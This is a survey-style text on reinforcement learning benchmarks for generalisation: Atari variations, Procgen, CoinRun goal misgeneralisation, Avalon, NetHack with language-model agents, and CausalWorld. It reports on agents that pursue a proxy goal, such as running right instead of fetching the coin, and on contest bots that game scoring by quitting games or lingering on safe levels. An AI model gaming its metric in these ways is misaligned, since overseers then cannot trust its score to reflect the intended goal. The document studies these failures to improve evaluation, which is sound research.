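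Blüml and colleagues also tested about 130 people on 15 games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation of it for another 15. People improved on 13 of the 15 games and did worse on *Bank Heist* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. IMPALA, the strongest of the learning algorithms on the variations, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

The comparison is not quite even, because people could learn during their 15 minutes on the variation, while the agents' networks were fixed. Some simplifications also remove a source of points. In *Kangaroo* the player earns points by punching monkeys as well as by reaching a baby kangaroo, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents prefer fighting to the rescue. An agent that had earned most of its points by fighting would lose them however well it understood the game. This does not explain PPO's score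 of 0, though, since the fruit and the baby were still there to reach.

An agent that fails after a colour change may still know how balls bounce but be unable to find a red one. Blüml and colleagues separated recognising objects from knowing how they behave by testing an agent that receives only masks showing where the objects are. Its *Breakout* score fell only from 259 to 256 when the paddle and ball turned red. But its *Freeway* score fell from 33 to 0 when the cars stopped, so that failure cannot be due to colour.

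HackAtari can change only what the console keeps in its memory. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 of the games so that a tester can edit the rules directly, for example by moving the ladders in *Kangaroo* or penalising punching. The rewritten games also run on graphics processors, which lets a PPO agent finish 100 million steps of training from pixels in less than an hour. PPO agents trained on 15 of the unmodified games usually did worse on altered versions than on the originals, and rarely did better. Scores from JAXtari and the ALE are not interchangeable, because the rewritten games don't copy every detail of the originals, and an agent trained on one may fail on the other.

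### Results from 2013 to 2026

DQN appeared in 2013 and learned joystick actions directly from pixels, and by 2015 it had reached human level on a large fraction of the games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, reports that in 2020 an agent with a controller that adjusted its learning to each game succeeded on all 57. Blüml and colleagues also date superhuman play on every game to 2020.

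Researchers have since tried to get good results with less experience or with a single agent. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, which learns from one copy of a game at a time instead of many running in parallel. Wayfarer identifies which parts of a game are hard to reach from one another and practises skills for moving between them, such as crossing a room. The rewards for practising these skills do not depend on the game's score, which helps in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent may need thousands of actions to earn its first points. In October 2026, Wayfarer had the best results on ten especially hard games of any agent that learns from one copy at a time, with the same settings for all ten.

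A single network that plays every game still does much worse than separate networks for each game. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that one such agent, JAT, had normalised scores of 7.72 on *Boxing*, 0.17 on *Alien* and 0.02 on *Beam Rider*. Adjusting the agent during play raised its score on *Alien* to 0.26 but left *Beam Rider* at 0.02.

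*Play to Generalize* (2025) trained a vision-language model on *Snake* and a rotation puzzle, then tested it on seven Atari games using the protocol of an earlier benchmark, Atari-GPT. The model sees the current image, the two before it and its own earlier responses. It chooses an action every eight frames instead of every four, but ten minutes of play still requires 4,500 responses. *TextAtari* (2025) tests language agents over 100,000 frames, about 28 minutes of play.

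A language model's score under these conditions should not go into the same table as DQN's or Wayfarer's, because the model has had no practice at the game but may have read about it, and it reacts half as often. Both tests date from mid-2025, and language models have since improved so much that the scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 could do.

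## Procgen: testing on levels the agent has not seen

To find out whether an Atari agent has learned more than one version of a game, a tester has to alter the game after training. Procgen makes this easier because each of its games can generate practically unlimited levels, and the tester can keep some out of training.

### From a seed to a level

A seed fixes everything that varies from one Procgen level to the next. In CoinRun, where the player runs and jumps to reach a coin, the seed sets the platforms, crates and obstacles. In Maze, it sets the walls and the size, from 3 by 3 cells to 25 by 25. In BigFish, where the player grows by eating smaller fish, it mostly sets when and where each fish appears. In Chaser, a game modelled on *Ms. Pac-Man*, it also determines the enemies' seemingly random decisions. The seed also selects the images for backgrounds and objects. Cobbe and colleagues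 believe that more than 99% of the levels are solvable.

The settings `start_level` and `num_levels` control which levels an agent meets. With `start_level=0` and `num_levels=200`, it trains on the first 200. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) then tests with `start_level=200` and `num_levels=0`, which means unlimited levels, so no training level can appear in the test. Cobbe and colleagues test on the full range of levels, which includes the training levels, but these make up too small a share to matter.

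### The generalisation gap and normalised return

The generalisation gap is an agent's average return on its training levels minus its average return on levels it has not seen. Because the games pay different amounts, Cobbe and colleagues also convert each return R to a normalised return:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

R_max is roughly the highest return a player can achieve. For StarPilot and FruitBot, where that figure is not obvious, it is the score of a PPO agent after 8 billion steps of training. R_min is the return of an agent trained with its view of the game blanked out.

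In Heist, the player collects coloured keys, opens locks and steals a gem for a reward of 10. On the easy setting, R_min is 3.5 and R_max is 10. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps. Their average return was 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on held-out ones.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 6.94 − 3.00 | 3.94 |
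| Normalised return, training levels | (6.94 − 3.5) / 6.5 | 0.53 |
| Normalised return, held-out levels | (3.00 − 3.5) / 6.5 | −0.08 |
| Normalised gap | 0.53 − (−0.08) | 0.61 |

A Heist level gives a reward of either 0 or 10, so the agents' average scores mean that they solved about 69% of the training levels and 30% of the new ones. Keshari also tested an agent that pressed buttons at random, which solved about 32% of the same new levels. The trained agents had therefore learned nothing measurable that helped on an unfamiliar level. The gap between training and new scores is not enough to show this, because an agent that scored 10 in training and 6.06 on new levels would have the same gap.

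A normalised return of 0 is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen, which may still learn a useful habit such as always moving right. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) incorrectly describes it as the score of random play, which can be lower. In CoinRun, R_min is 5, but random play earned 3.28 on Keshari's held-out levels, a normalised return of −0.34.

### How many levels an agent needs

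Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on new ones. Agents trained on small sets almost always did much worse on the new levels than on the ones they had trained on. OpenAI's summary was that agents needed 500 to 1,000 levels in every game before they could generalise. Generalisation begins in that range, but closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels in some games. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels, near the start of the range, and expect better algorithms to raise the test scores.

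In some games, the gap between training and test performance was small only because the agents also did badly on their training levels, so a small gap does not always indicate good generalisation.

In many games, returns on the *training* levels also rose once the training set was large enough, although in ordinary machine learning a larger set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set acts as a curriculum, in which what an agent learns on some levels helps it on others. Their exploration tests fit this explanation. For eight of the games, they picked one difficult level where random play almost never earns a reward. PPO agents trained only on that level still had an average return of 0 after 200 million steps.

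The number of levels an agent needs also depends on its reward. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO agents on generated *Super Mario Bros.* levels. All the agents earned reward for making progress and finishing levels. "Killers" also earned reward for defeating enemies, and "collectors" for picking up coins and power-ups. The table shows the share of 1,000 held-out levels that each type won.

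| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

Arimura and colleagues counted a level as won if any of ten attempts succeeded, so an agent's chance of winning on a single attempt was lower than the share of levels it won. They suggest that killers did worse with 50,000 training levels because every agent trained for the same number of steps, which left less practice on each level.

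These figures come from agents that learned a game from scratch, and they may not apply to other kinds of training. *Witness* (2026) reports that gains from training on puzzle games with fixed levels carried over to unseen boards with the same rules. The researchers concluded that they could concentrate on varying the rules instead of the levels, though they compared only a few games.

### Larger networks, difficulty and cost

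Cobbe and colleagues compared networks of four sizes. Three used the IMPALA design, with either the original number of image filters in each layer or two or four times as many. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of parameters. The fourth was a smaller network often used for Atari. Larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels, while the smallest almost completely failed to train.

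Trumpp and colleagues found that part of this advantage depends on how a network uses its parameters. The IMPALA network's image-processing layers output a value for every position in the picture, so the next layer needs a very large number of connections, about 73% of all parameters in the double-width version. When a programming mistake cut that layer to a tiny fraction of its size, the agent still played well. The researchers then replaced the position-by-position values with an average over the whole picture. Across the 16 games, their largest network scored 17% higher on new levels than the IMPALA network, with 35% fewer parameters.

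Averaging makes an agent's choices less sensitive to exactly where things appear on the screen. It helped most in games where the view is not centred on the player. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) also reports better results on new Procgen levels with a network that learns to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of the game's state.

The difficulty setting changes the range of levels a game generates, and individual levels still vary a lot within each setting. Cobbe and colleagues give these recommendations and costs for PPO:

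| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 200 | 500 |
| Training steps | 25 million | 200 million |
| GPU time for one game | about 3 hours | about 24 hours |
| GPU time for all 16 games, one run each | about 48 hours | about 384 hours |

Later work does not always use the original number of training levels and steps for the hard setting. Trumpp and colleagues trained on 1,000 hard levels for 100 million steps, so a tester needs to check both numbers before comparing two "hard" scores.

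### Choosing actions during the test

A PPO agent gives each of the 15 actions a probability. During a test, it can pick an action at random according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. After 8 million steps of training on easy levels, Keshari tested the same agents both ways on held-out levels.

| Game | Random play | Picking by probability | Always the most probable |
|---|---|---|---|
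| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |

In Miner, the same network scored five times as high as random play under one rule for choosing actions and below random play under the other. One plausible reason is that, without some randomness, an agent with only a slight preference among actions may repeat the same failing move forever. These agents had trained for a third of the recommended time, and the two rules should agree more closely once an agent strongly prefers one action.

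Keshari also checked the published code of 12 Procgen projects. Eleven tested on held-out levels, and for agents of this type, all eleven sampled actions according to their probabilities. In nine of them, the test code did not explicitly set how actions were chosen. Someone who writes a new test that always takes the most probable action could therefore get a very different score from earlier work, even with the same agent. A useful report states how actions were chosen and gives the score of random play on both sets of levels.

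### What held-out levels leave out

Cobbe and colleagues state that success in Procgen depends mainly on recognising important objects on the screen and responding with the right movements. An agent that jumps whenever a saw is close can do well on many new CoinRun levels without predicting anything beyond the next second or two. The rules stay the same between training and test, so the score does not measure whether the agent could adapt to new rules, such as the player jumping half as high.

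*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes Maze and Heist, which both require finding a route, as the hardest Procgen games for generalisation, where most earlier methods had barely improved on random movement. The researchers trained agents to copy human players, and the agents did better on new levels when the researchers had hidden part of the task information from those players. A player who cannot see the way through a maze has to search for it, and searching is useful in any maze.

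Another weakness is that the held-out levels come from the same generator as the training levels. If all the generated levels share a feature, an agent can pass the test by relying on it.

### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, the player starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and there were no other rewards. The agents learned to get past the obstacles and reach the coin reliably.

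Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at a random reachable place in each level. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

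Counting collected coins can hide the problem, because an agent running right will often touch a coin in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often agents would pass through an invisible coin, and found that they collected the visible coin somewhat more often. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, reports that in a similar experiment the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple baseline agent. The researchers thought that this small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava, and they saw the agent run past coins without seeking them out.

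Langosco and colleagues also examined what the agent had learned instead of "get the coin". PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images from different parts of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no significant difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far. The actor had therefore learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

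### Why held-out levels did not reveal it

On every level from the original generator, running to the far end also collects the coin. An agent that has learned only to reach the end therefore earns the same return as one that has learned to look for the coin, on both training and held-out levels. Adding more levels does not help. Langosco and colleagues used ten times as many as Cobbe and colleagues had needed to close the generalization gap, but the coin was in the same place on every level.

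In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a substitute goal, such as reaching the end, a proxy goal. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. An agent's score on such a level therefore cannot show which goal it has learned.

A few training levels that separate getting the coin from running to the end may not be enough to teach the agent the right goal. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the coin is away from the end in 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01 of its average return by ignoring those coins, so training that stops slightly short of the best possible policy may leave the wrong goal in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen, but not that it must. In practice,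 Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on levels with high *regret*, which is the best possible return on a level minus the return the agent actually gets. An agent that ignores a moved coin has high regret on that level, so the method selects more levels like it. In grid-world mazes, the method was more resistant to goal misgeneralisation than training on randomly chosen levels, but did not always prevent it. The method also needs a generator that can produce distinguishing levels, which the standard CoinRun generator cannot.

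Agents also make this mistake with features other than position. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in Maze to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In a game they adapted from Heist, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

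The test with the passable end wall changed a rule of the game. The others changed only the starting arrangement, so they fall between ordinary held-out levels and changed rules. They also make it harder to infer what an agent knows about the world from its score. The CoinRun agent's low return with a moved coin is weak evidence that it did not know how to jump a chasm or avoid a saw, and it could earn a high return on held-out levels without necessarily learning what the coin was for.

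### Avalon and finer control of levels

Langosco and colleagues had to modify the games because a Procgen seed sets many things at once. If an agent fails on a new level, the cause could be a wider gap, an unfamiliar background or an extra enemy. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates benchmarks like Procgen from controllable ones, where a tester can set the factors more directly. CausalWorld lets a tester set physical properties in this way.

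*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) is a three-dimensional survival game with generated worlds. The tester can change the width of a gap or the number of predators and keep everything else the same, and so can find the width at which an agent starts to fail. Avalon uses the Gym interface and has 20 tasks, which differ only in the world around the agent. They all have the same physics and the same reward, the change in the agent's energy. In the climbing task, for example, the agent can reach food only by climbing.

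Albrecht and colleagues tested agents on 50 fixed worlds per task and set the scale so that random play scores 0 and the average human scores 1. The human scores came from 32 people playing for a total of about 215 hours. After 500 million steps of training on the 16 basic tasks, an IMPALA agent averaged 0.27 on those tasks and 0.04 on the other four, which combine several skills. These baselines are from 2022 and are weak evidence of what newer agents could do.

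Even with finer control, a score can be ambiguous. Some agents learned to open doors by jumping while holding the latch, so they earned points without necessarily understanding how doors work. The standard benchmark also turns off most of the available variation, including in the colours and sizes of objects. To test whether an agent depends on one of these properties, a tester has to turn that variation on.

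## NetHack: measuring progress in a long game with random dungeons

A Procgen agent can master its training levels, so testers mainly need to know whether its skill carries over to new ones. In NetHack, a winning game can take days and most agents die near the start, so testers first have to decide how to score a losing game.

### The game and its software

The player guides a hero through a dungeon of more than 50 levels. To win, the hero must reach the bottom, take the Amulet of Yendor, climb back out, survive five especially hard final levels and offer the amulet to a god. Players call this ascending. If the hero dies, the player must start again at the top of a different dungeon.

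Landmarks such as the Oracle and the entrance to the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, are in different places in each game. Chance also affects fights and other events during play. The player sees one level at a time. The game has more than 450 items and 580 types of monster, and the player has to find out what many of the items do. The hero's role matters too, since a valkyrie is much easier to keep alive than a tourist.

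Küttler and colleagues kept all of this in the NetHack Learning Environment (NLE). A human player sees the dungeon as letters and punctuation marks. The NLE gives the agent a grid of 21 by 79 numbers, each standing for one of 5,991 possible symbols. The agent also receives the hero's statistics, such as health and hunger, the inventory, and a line of English text describing what just happened. Even simple acts can take several commands. To throw a dagger, the agent presses `t`, then the item's letter, then a direction.

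### Seven tasks and the first results

Küttler and colleagues defined seven tasks, each with its own reward: reaching the stairs to the next level, reaching them with the hero's pet alongside, eating, collecting gold, scoring points, seeing new parts of the dungeon (the "scout" task) and finding the Oracle. They trained agents on each task for a billion steps with IMPALA, the method also used for several of the Procgen and Atari agents. The agents could only move, search, kick and eat. The table shows averages from the end of training.

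| Task | Monk | Valkyrie | Wizard | Tourist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the stairs | 77% | 75% | 80% | 50% |
| Reaches the stairs with the pet | 62% | 63% | 67% | 26% |
| In-game points | 748 | 573 | 314 | 11 |

The agents learned to kick open locked doors and to search walls for secret passages. Both skills are hard to discover because a kick that hits a wall injures the hero and a search may take many turns to reveal anything. Only one agent found the Oracle, once, by luck. Point scores depend heavily on the role, so a NetHack score is hard to interpret unless the tester names the character. Küttler and colleagues also ask researchers to report the allowed commands, any hard-coded sequences of commands and the number of training seeds.

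The gap between training and held-out dungeons became narrow at 1,000 training seeds, while some Procgen games needed 10,000 levels. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because one NetHack seed generates a whole dungeon. An agent that reaches the fifth level in each of 1,000 dungeons has seen about 5,000 maps. The agents were also not strong players, since even the monk's 748 points came from the early part of the game.

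### Points, depth and milestones

Küttler and colleagues would consider NetHack solved once an agent wins ten games in a row, in unseen dungeons and with randomly chosen characters. In 2020 they thought this was out of reach for the foreseeable future and recommended comparing agents by in-game score in the meantime.

The hero earns points by killing monsters, collecting gold, going deeper and learning what items do. New monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can keep collecting points near the surface. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that an agent that maximised points perfectly would therefore never finish the game. Expert players, by contrast, often avoid fights to keep the hero's experience level low, since stronger monsters appear as it rises.

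Winning scores also vary widely. A player can win with as few as 12,200 points, while the average winning game in a sample of 20,000 scored 6.98 million, according to *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022).

| Measure | What raises it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| In-game points | Kills, gold, depth, knowledge of items | An agent can stay on easy levels and keep killing |
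| Deepest level | Going down | A hero can fall through a hole, or hurry down too weak to survive |
| Milestones, such as reaching the Oracle | Getting to a named place | An agent that just misses the place gets nothing |
| Squares seen | Exploring | An agent can search safe levels thoroughly without preparing for dangerous ones |

The NLE's own experiments show how much these measures can differ. Monk agents trained to explore got about as deep as those trained to score points (level 5.5 on average against 5.4), but they earned fewer points and gained less experience. ICLR Blogposts recommends counting squares seen, partly because their number is finite. An agent that had seen every square would have visited the final level, where the hero can ascend.

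### Hand-written bots against learned agents

At the NetHack Challenge in 2021, entrants could write a program by hand, train a neural network or combine the two. The organisers rotated the hero's role, race, alignment and gender, and ran each finalist for 4,096 games at a time. They ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median points. No agent ascended in more than half a million games, so median points decided the ranking.

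Hand-written bots took the top three places. The best of them, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300 points, almost three times that of the best neural entry. The best single game by a bot scored five times as much as the best by a neural entry. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) reports a lead of more than four times in median score. It may have used a different neural entry for the comparison, because the best one, RAPH, was a hybrid. RAPH's programmers wrote the rules for exploring, eating and handling items, and a network trained by reinforcement learning took over when a monster was near.

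AutoAscend's rules for food encode its programmers' knowledge of the game. The bot eats fresh, safe corpses until the hero is full. If there are none, it eats stored rations when the hero is hungry. If the hero is fainting from hunger, it prays, but never within 500 turns of the last prayer. A learning agent would have to discover each rule through trial and error, with little reward for most of them until much later. According to the organisers' NetHack Challenge report, both winning bot teams had originally meant to enter the neural track, but found that their hand-written methods scaled better.

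The first-place bot did not learn by playing. Its score reflected its programmers' knowledge of NetHack, while RAPH's reflected a mixture of human knowledge and training. The scores alone do not show where an agent's knowledge came from.

The scoring also rewarded odd behaviour. Some entries kept weak heroes on the first level, where they were safer from monsters but ran out of food. Others ended a game once the score was high enough, to save time for the remaining games. AutoAscend quit about a third of its games, and RAPH quit almost half. Hambro and colleagues concluded that a future contest should use a measure closer to real progress, perhaps a list of achievements.

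An agent can also score low because of its interface rather than ignorance of the game. Many neural agents see only part of the game's menus, or none of them, so they may press keys in a menu without knowing it is open. ICLR Blogposts describes an improved interface that shows the agent each open menu and lets it choose an entry directly. Together with several similar changes, this modestly improved an agent trained from scratch, so part of the earlier agents' weakness came from the interface.

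### How BALROG turns a game into a percentage

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs language models on six games, replaces NetHack's points with a percentage of progress. It uses records of games played by people to calculate how likely a player who reached a given dungeon level was to win in the end. It does the same for each experience level, which rises as the hero grows stronger. Starting values count as 0% and winning, called ascension, counts as 100%.

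If d\* is the deepest dungeon level in a game and x\* is the highest experience level, then

progress = max(p_dungeon(d\*), p_experience(x\*)),

where the two functions look up the values from the human games. BartekCupial, in *NetHack Progression Metric*, gives the example of a hero who has reached dungeon level 15, worth 30%, and experience level 12, worth 33%. The progress is the larger number, 33%.

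Taking the maximum avoids penalising players who gain strength before going down or those who go down early. Staying near the surface earns credit only as long as the hero keeps gaining experience levels, and killing weak monsters eventually does little to help with that.

The percentage is not the agent's own chance of winning, though. Most people who reach level 15 have a strong hero and know how to use it. An agent that fell down a series of holes to the same level would also receive 30%, but might die on the next turn. Averaging over several games can also give very different agents the same score. An agent that won one game in 20 and scored 0% in the rest would average 5%, the same as an agent that reached 5% every time and never came close to winning. A tester should report the individual results, or at least the best one, next to the average.

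According to ICLR Blogposts, the measure is sound for evaluation but too sparse for training, because it changes only when the hero reaches a new level of either kind. BartekCupial's software still includes a version of NetHack that uses progress as its reward.

In Paglieri and colleagues' tests in late 2024, the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%, and GPT-4o averaged 0.37%. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page lists four models at 0. These averages came from only five games each, whereas Küttler and colleagues asked for 1,000. Five is still the default, as the set-up in *AutoMem* (2026) shows. With so few games, one lucky descent can change a model's rank.

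### Building small tests with MiniHack

A tester can't tell from an average of 1.57% what went wrong. The agent may have been unable to find the stairs, or may have found them and lost a fight. MiniHack, a toolkit released in 2021 and built on the NLE, lets a tester examine such abilities separately. The tester specifies the rooms, monsters, objects and traps in a short description or a few lines of Python, and the game's own rules apply in that small world.

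In the Corridor tasks, for example, the agent has to find a staircase among several rooms, opening or kicking doors and searching for hidden passages. In the hard Wand of Death task, it has to find a wand and use it to kill a minotaur blocking the way to the stairs. The Quest tasks combine these challenges and add a river of lava, which the agent can cross with an object that freezes the lava or makes the hero float. Many of the tasks change the map between episodes, so these tasks test whether the agent can apply rules it knows to new layouts.

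A tester can ask an even narrower question. In one of ICLR Blogposts' tasks, the hero starts with a ring of either fire or cold resistance and has to choose between fiery and icy enemies, so an agent must read its inventory to do better than guessing.

Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, used MiniHack to test how much a language model's results depend on the size of its actions. They gave GPT-5 either single keystrokes or a library of "skills", small programs such as `explore` and `fight_melee` that each carry out many keystrokes. Its success rate was 28% with keystrokes and 97% with skills in the hard Wand of Death task, and 0% and 25% in the hardest Quest task. GPT-5 evidently understood what the wand was for, since no skill decided when to use it, and much of its difficulty came from carrying out the plan one key at a time.

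### Language-model agents in 2026

Cupiał and colleagues also ran 14 language models on the full game. The hero was always a human valkyrie, and a game ended after 5,000 steps or after 150 steps without progress. GPT-5 played 32 games under each condition, and the other models played 64. Their skill library for NetHack contains 78 programs. The table shows average progress on BALROG's scale and the average deepest level reached for some of the models. It also includes a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, before and after reinforcement learning with the game's points as reward.

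| Model | Progress, keystrokes | Progress, skills | Deepest level, keystrokes | Deepest level, skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.78% | 4.64% | 1.50 | 5.73 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.39% | 2.88% | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.76% | 2.24% | 1.05 | 3.09 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, untrained | 0.29% | 1.49% | 1.17 | 2.45 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, trained | 1.94% | 4.36% | 1.54 | 5.51 |

With skills, GPT-5 reached level 4 in 84% of its games and level 8 in 25%. With keystrokes, it reached level 4 in only 3%. Skills also reduced the cost of a game from about $50 to about $6, because the model made fewer decisions. The small model nearly matched GPT-5 after training. It overtook GPT-5, with 5.25%, when Cupiał and colleagues trained it on games played by a larger model before applying reinforcement learning.

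These figures understate what the best models of 2026 can do. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the limit of 5,000 steps put a win practically out of reach. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes a game that GPT-6 Astra won on September 21, 2026, playing a dwarven valkyrie on the public server Hardfought. The win took 37,140 turns and counts as 100% on BALROG's scale.

The winning agent had written its own harness, the software that passes the game's screen to the model and the model's commands back to the game. The agent sent commands in batches, left tedious jobs to helper programs and kept its notes in files. Kenny, who had spent months building such software by hand, wrote none of this harness. The agent came close to winning on its first attempt and won on its third.

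This is a far greater achievement than any benchmark score above, but it measures something different. Kenny did not fix the seeds or set a step limit, and one win in three attempts is well short of the ten in a row, with random characters, that Küttler and colleagues had in mind. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes the wins so far by bots and language models as narrow and dependent on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly roles.

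Antithesis, a company whose software searches through a program's possible behaviours to find bugs, reported in November 2026 that the software finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of NetHack dungeons. Searching for a winning path is a different task from playing one game with one life. Küttler and colleagues forbid agents to save and reload a game during a test, because a player who can go back and try again does not need to foresee danger. They also forbid manipulating the random number generator, which a bot called SWAGGINZZZ did in 2019 to win an earlier version of the game at record speed.

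### Agents that have read the guides

A language model may have read NetHack's wiki, players' guides and discussions of its source code before its first game. Paglieri and colleagues tested models for this knowledge with five questions, such as what happens when the hero eats rotten food (the hero may die) or climbs the stairs out of the first level (the game ends at once). They then checked whether each model avoided these mistakes when playing. GPT-4o answered all five questions correctly, yet it ate rotten food and left the dungeon by the stairs. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap.

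Their results also contain the reverse case. Gemini 1.5 Flash didn't know that a hero can choke to death by overeating, but its heroes never choked, perhaps only because they didn't eat enough. A handful of short games can therefore make a model look more or less knowledgeable than it is.

Written knowledge can also affect a score through an agent's prompt or tools. BALROG's instructions include tips, such as engraving the word "Elbereth" to frighten many monsters away. The prompt in *PRO-LONG* (2026) gives the keys for engraving it. Cupiał and colleagues' library has a skill called `dip_for_excalibur`, whose name alone reveals one of the game's secrets, how to get a famous sword. Kenny describes Astra's game as open book, including the source. A score from any of these set-ups measures how well an agent uses what people have told it, which is a serious test in a game this long.

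Random dungeons stop an agent from memorising a route, but reading the wiki still helps, because its advice is about how monsters and items behave, which is the same in every dungeon. To see learning during play, a tester needs facts that change from game to game. One such fact in NetHack is the effect of each colour of potion, which the player has to discover again in every game. A player might drink one potion, find that it paralyses the hero, and later throw another of the same colour at an enemy. Paglieri and colleagues saw little of this kind of experimentation in the models of 2024. A tester could build a MiniHack room around it and count how often an agent that has seen the effect of one potion makes use of another of the same colour.

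## CausalWorld: changing one property of the world at a time

In CausalWorld, a tester can make a block heavier or the floor more slippery with a single call, without changing anything else. If the agent's score then falls, the tester knows that the change caused it. In NetHack, monsters and items behave the same way in every dungeon, and a tester who wants them to behave differently has to alter the game.

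### The robot and its building tasks

The simulated robot copies TriFinger, an open-source robot with three fingers of three joints each. A laboratory can build the real robot for about $5,000 and use it to test a policy trained in simulation. These tests can only include changes that are physically possible in the laboratory, which excludes weaker gravity.

In every task, the agent must fill a goal shape with blocks and has ten seconds per block. Ahmed and colleagues provide eight task generators, each producing one kind of goal shape.

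| Generator | What the robot has to do | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing | Push a block to a place on the floor | 1 |
| Picking | Lift a block and hold it in the air | 1 |
| Pick and Place | Move a block over a fixed barrier | 1 |
| Stacking2 | Put one block on top of another | 2 |
| Towers | Stack blocks exactly above each other | Several |
| Stacked Blocks | Build a wall-like structure that small errors can topple | Several |
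| Creative Stacked Blocks | Build a structure of which only the bottom and top levels are shown | Several |
| General | Rebuild an arrangement that formed when blocks fell and came to rest | Several |

The guide CausalWorld's *Task distributions* adds a starter task, Reaching, in which the fingers only have to get to three points in space.

By default the agent observes a list of numbers. The first 28 give the time left and the state of the fingers, another 17 describe each block, and 11 describe each part of the goal. The list has 56 numbers in Pushing and 84 in Stacking2, so a network built for one-block tasks cannot accept the two-block input without changes. The list includes each block's size, position, orientation and speed, but not its mass or colour, or the friction of the floor. The other mode replaces the list with six camera images.

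An action is nine numbers, one per joint. They can set joint positions, joint torques or fingertip positions, or changes to any of these. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (He, Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) used joint positions, partly because fingertip control was not deterministic in the version of CausalWorld used. Its agents held each action for three simulation steps, which gave them 834 decisions in ten seconds. CausalWorld's default is ten steps, or about 250 decisions, so a million time steps in one paper may cover over three times as much robot movement as in another.

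### Setting a variable directly

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. An agent can move a block only by pushing it, but a tester can change the block's position directly, along with properties that pushing doesn't affect, such as its mass.

Ahmed and colleagues describe the simulated world as a structural causal model, which writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. For a block on the floor, a simplified version is

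x′ = f(x, p, m, U),

where x is the block's present position, p the positions of the fingers, m the block's mass, U the noise and x′ the block's position a moment later. Setting m to 90 grams leaves f as it was but changes what the same push achieves. Colour does not appear in the function. A good agent should therefore act differently when a block becomes heavier and exactly as before when it turns from red to blue.

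The call for the heavier block would be `env.do_intervention({'tool_block': {'mass': 0.09}})`. It returns the new observation and a flag that shows whether the intervention succeeded. A tester should record the flag so they can count episodes in which the change failed as unchanged.

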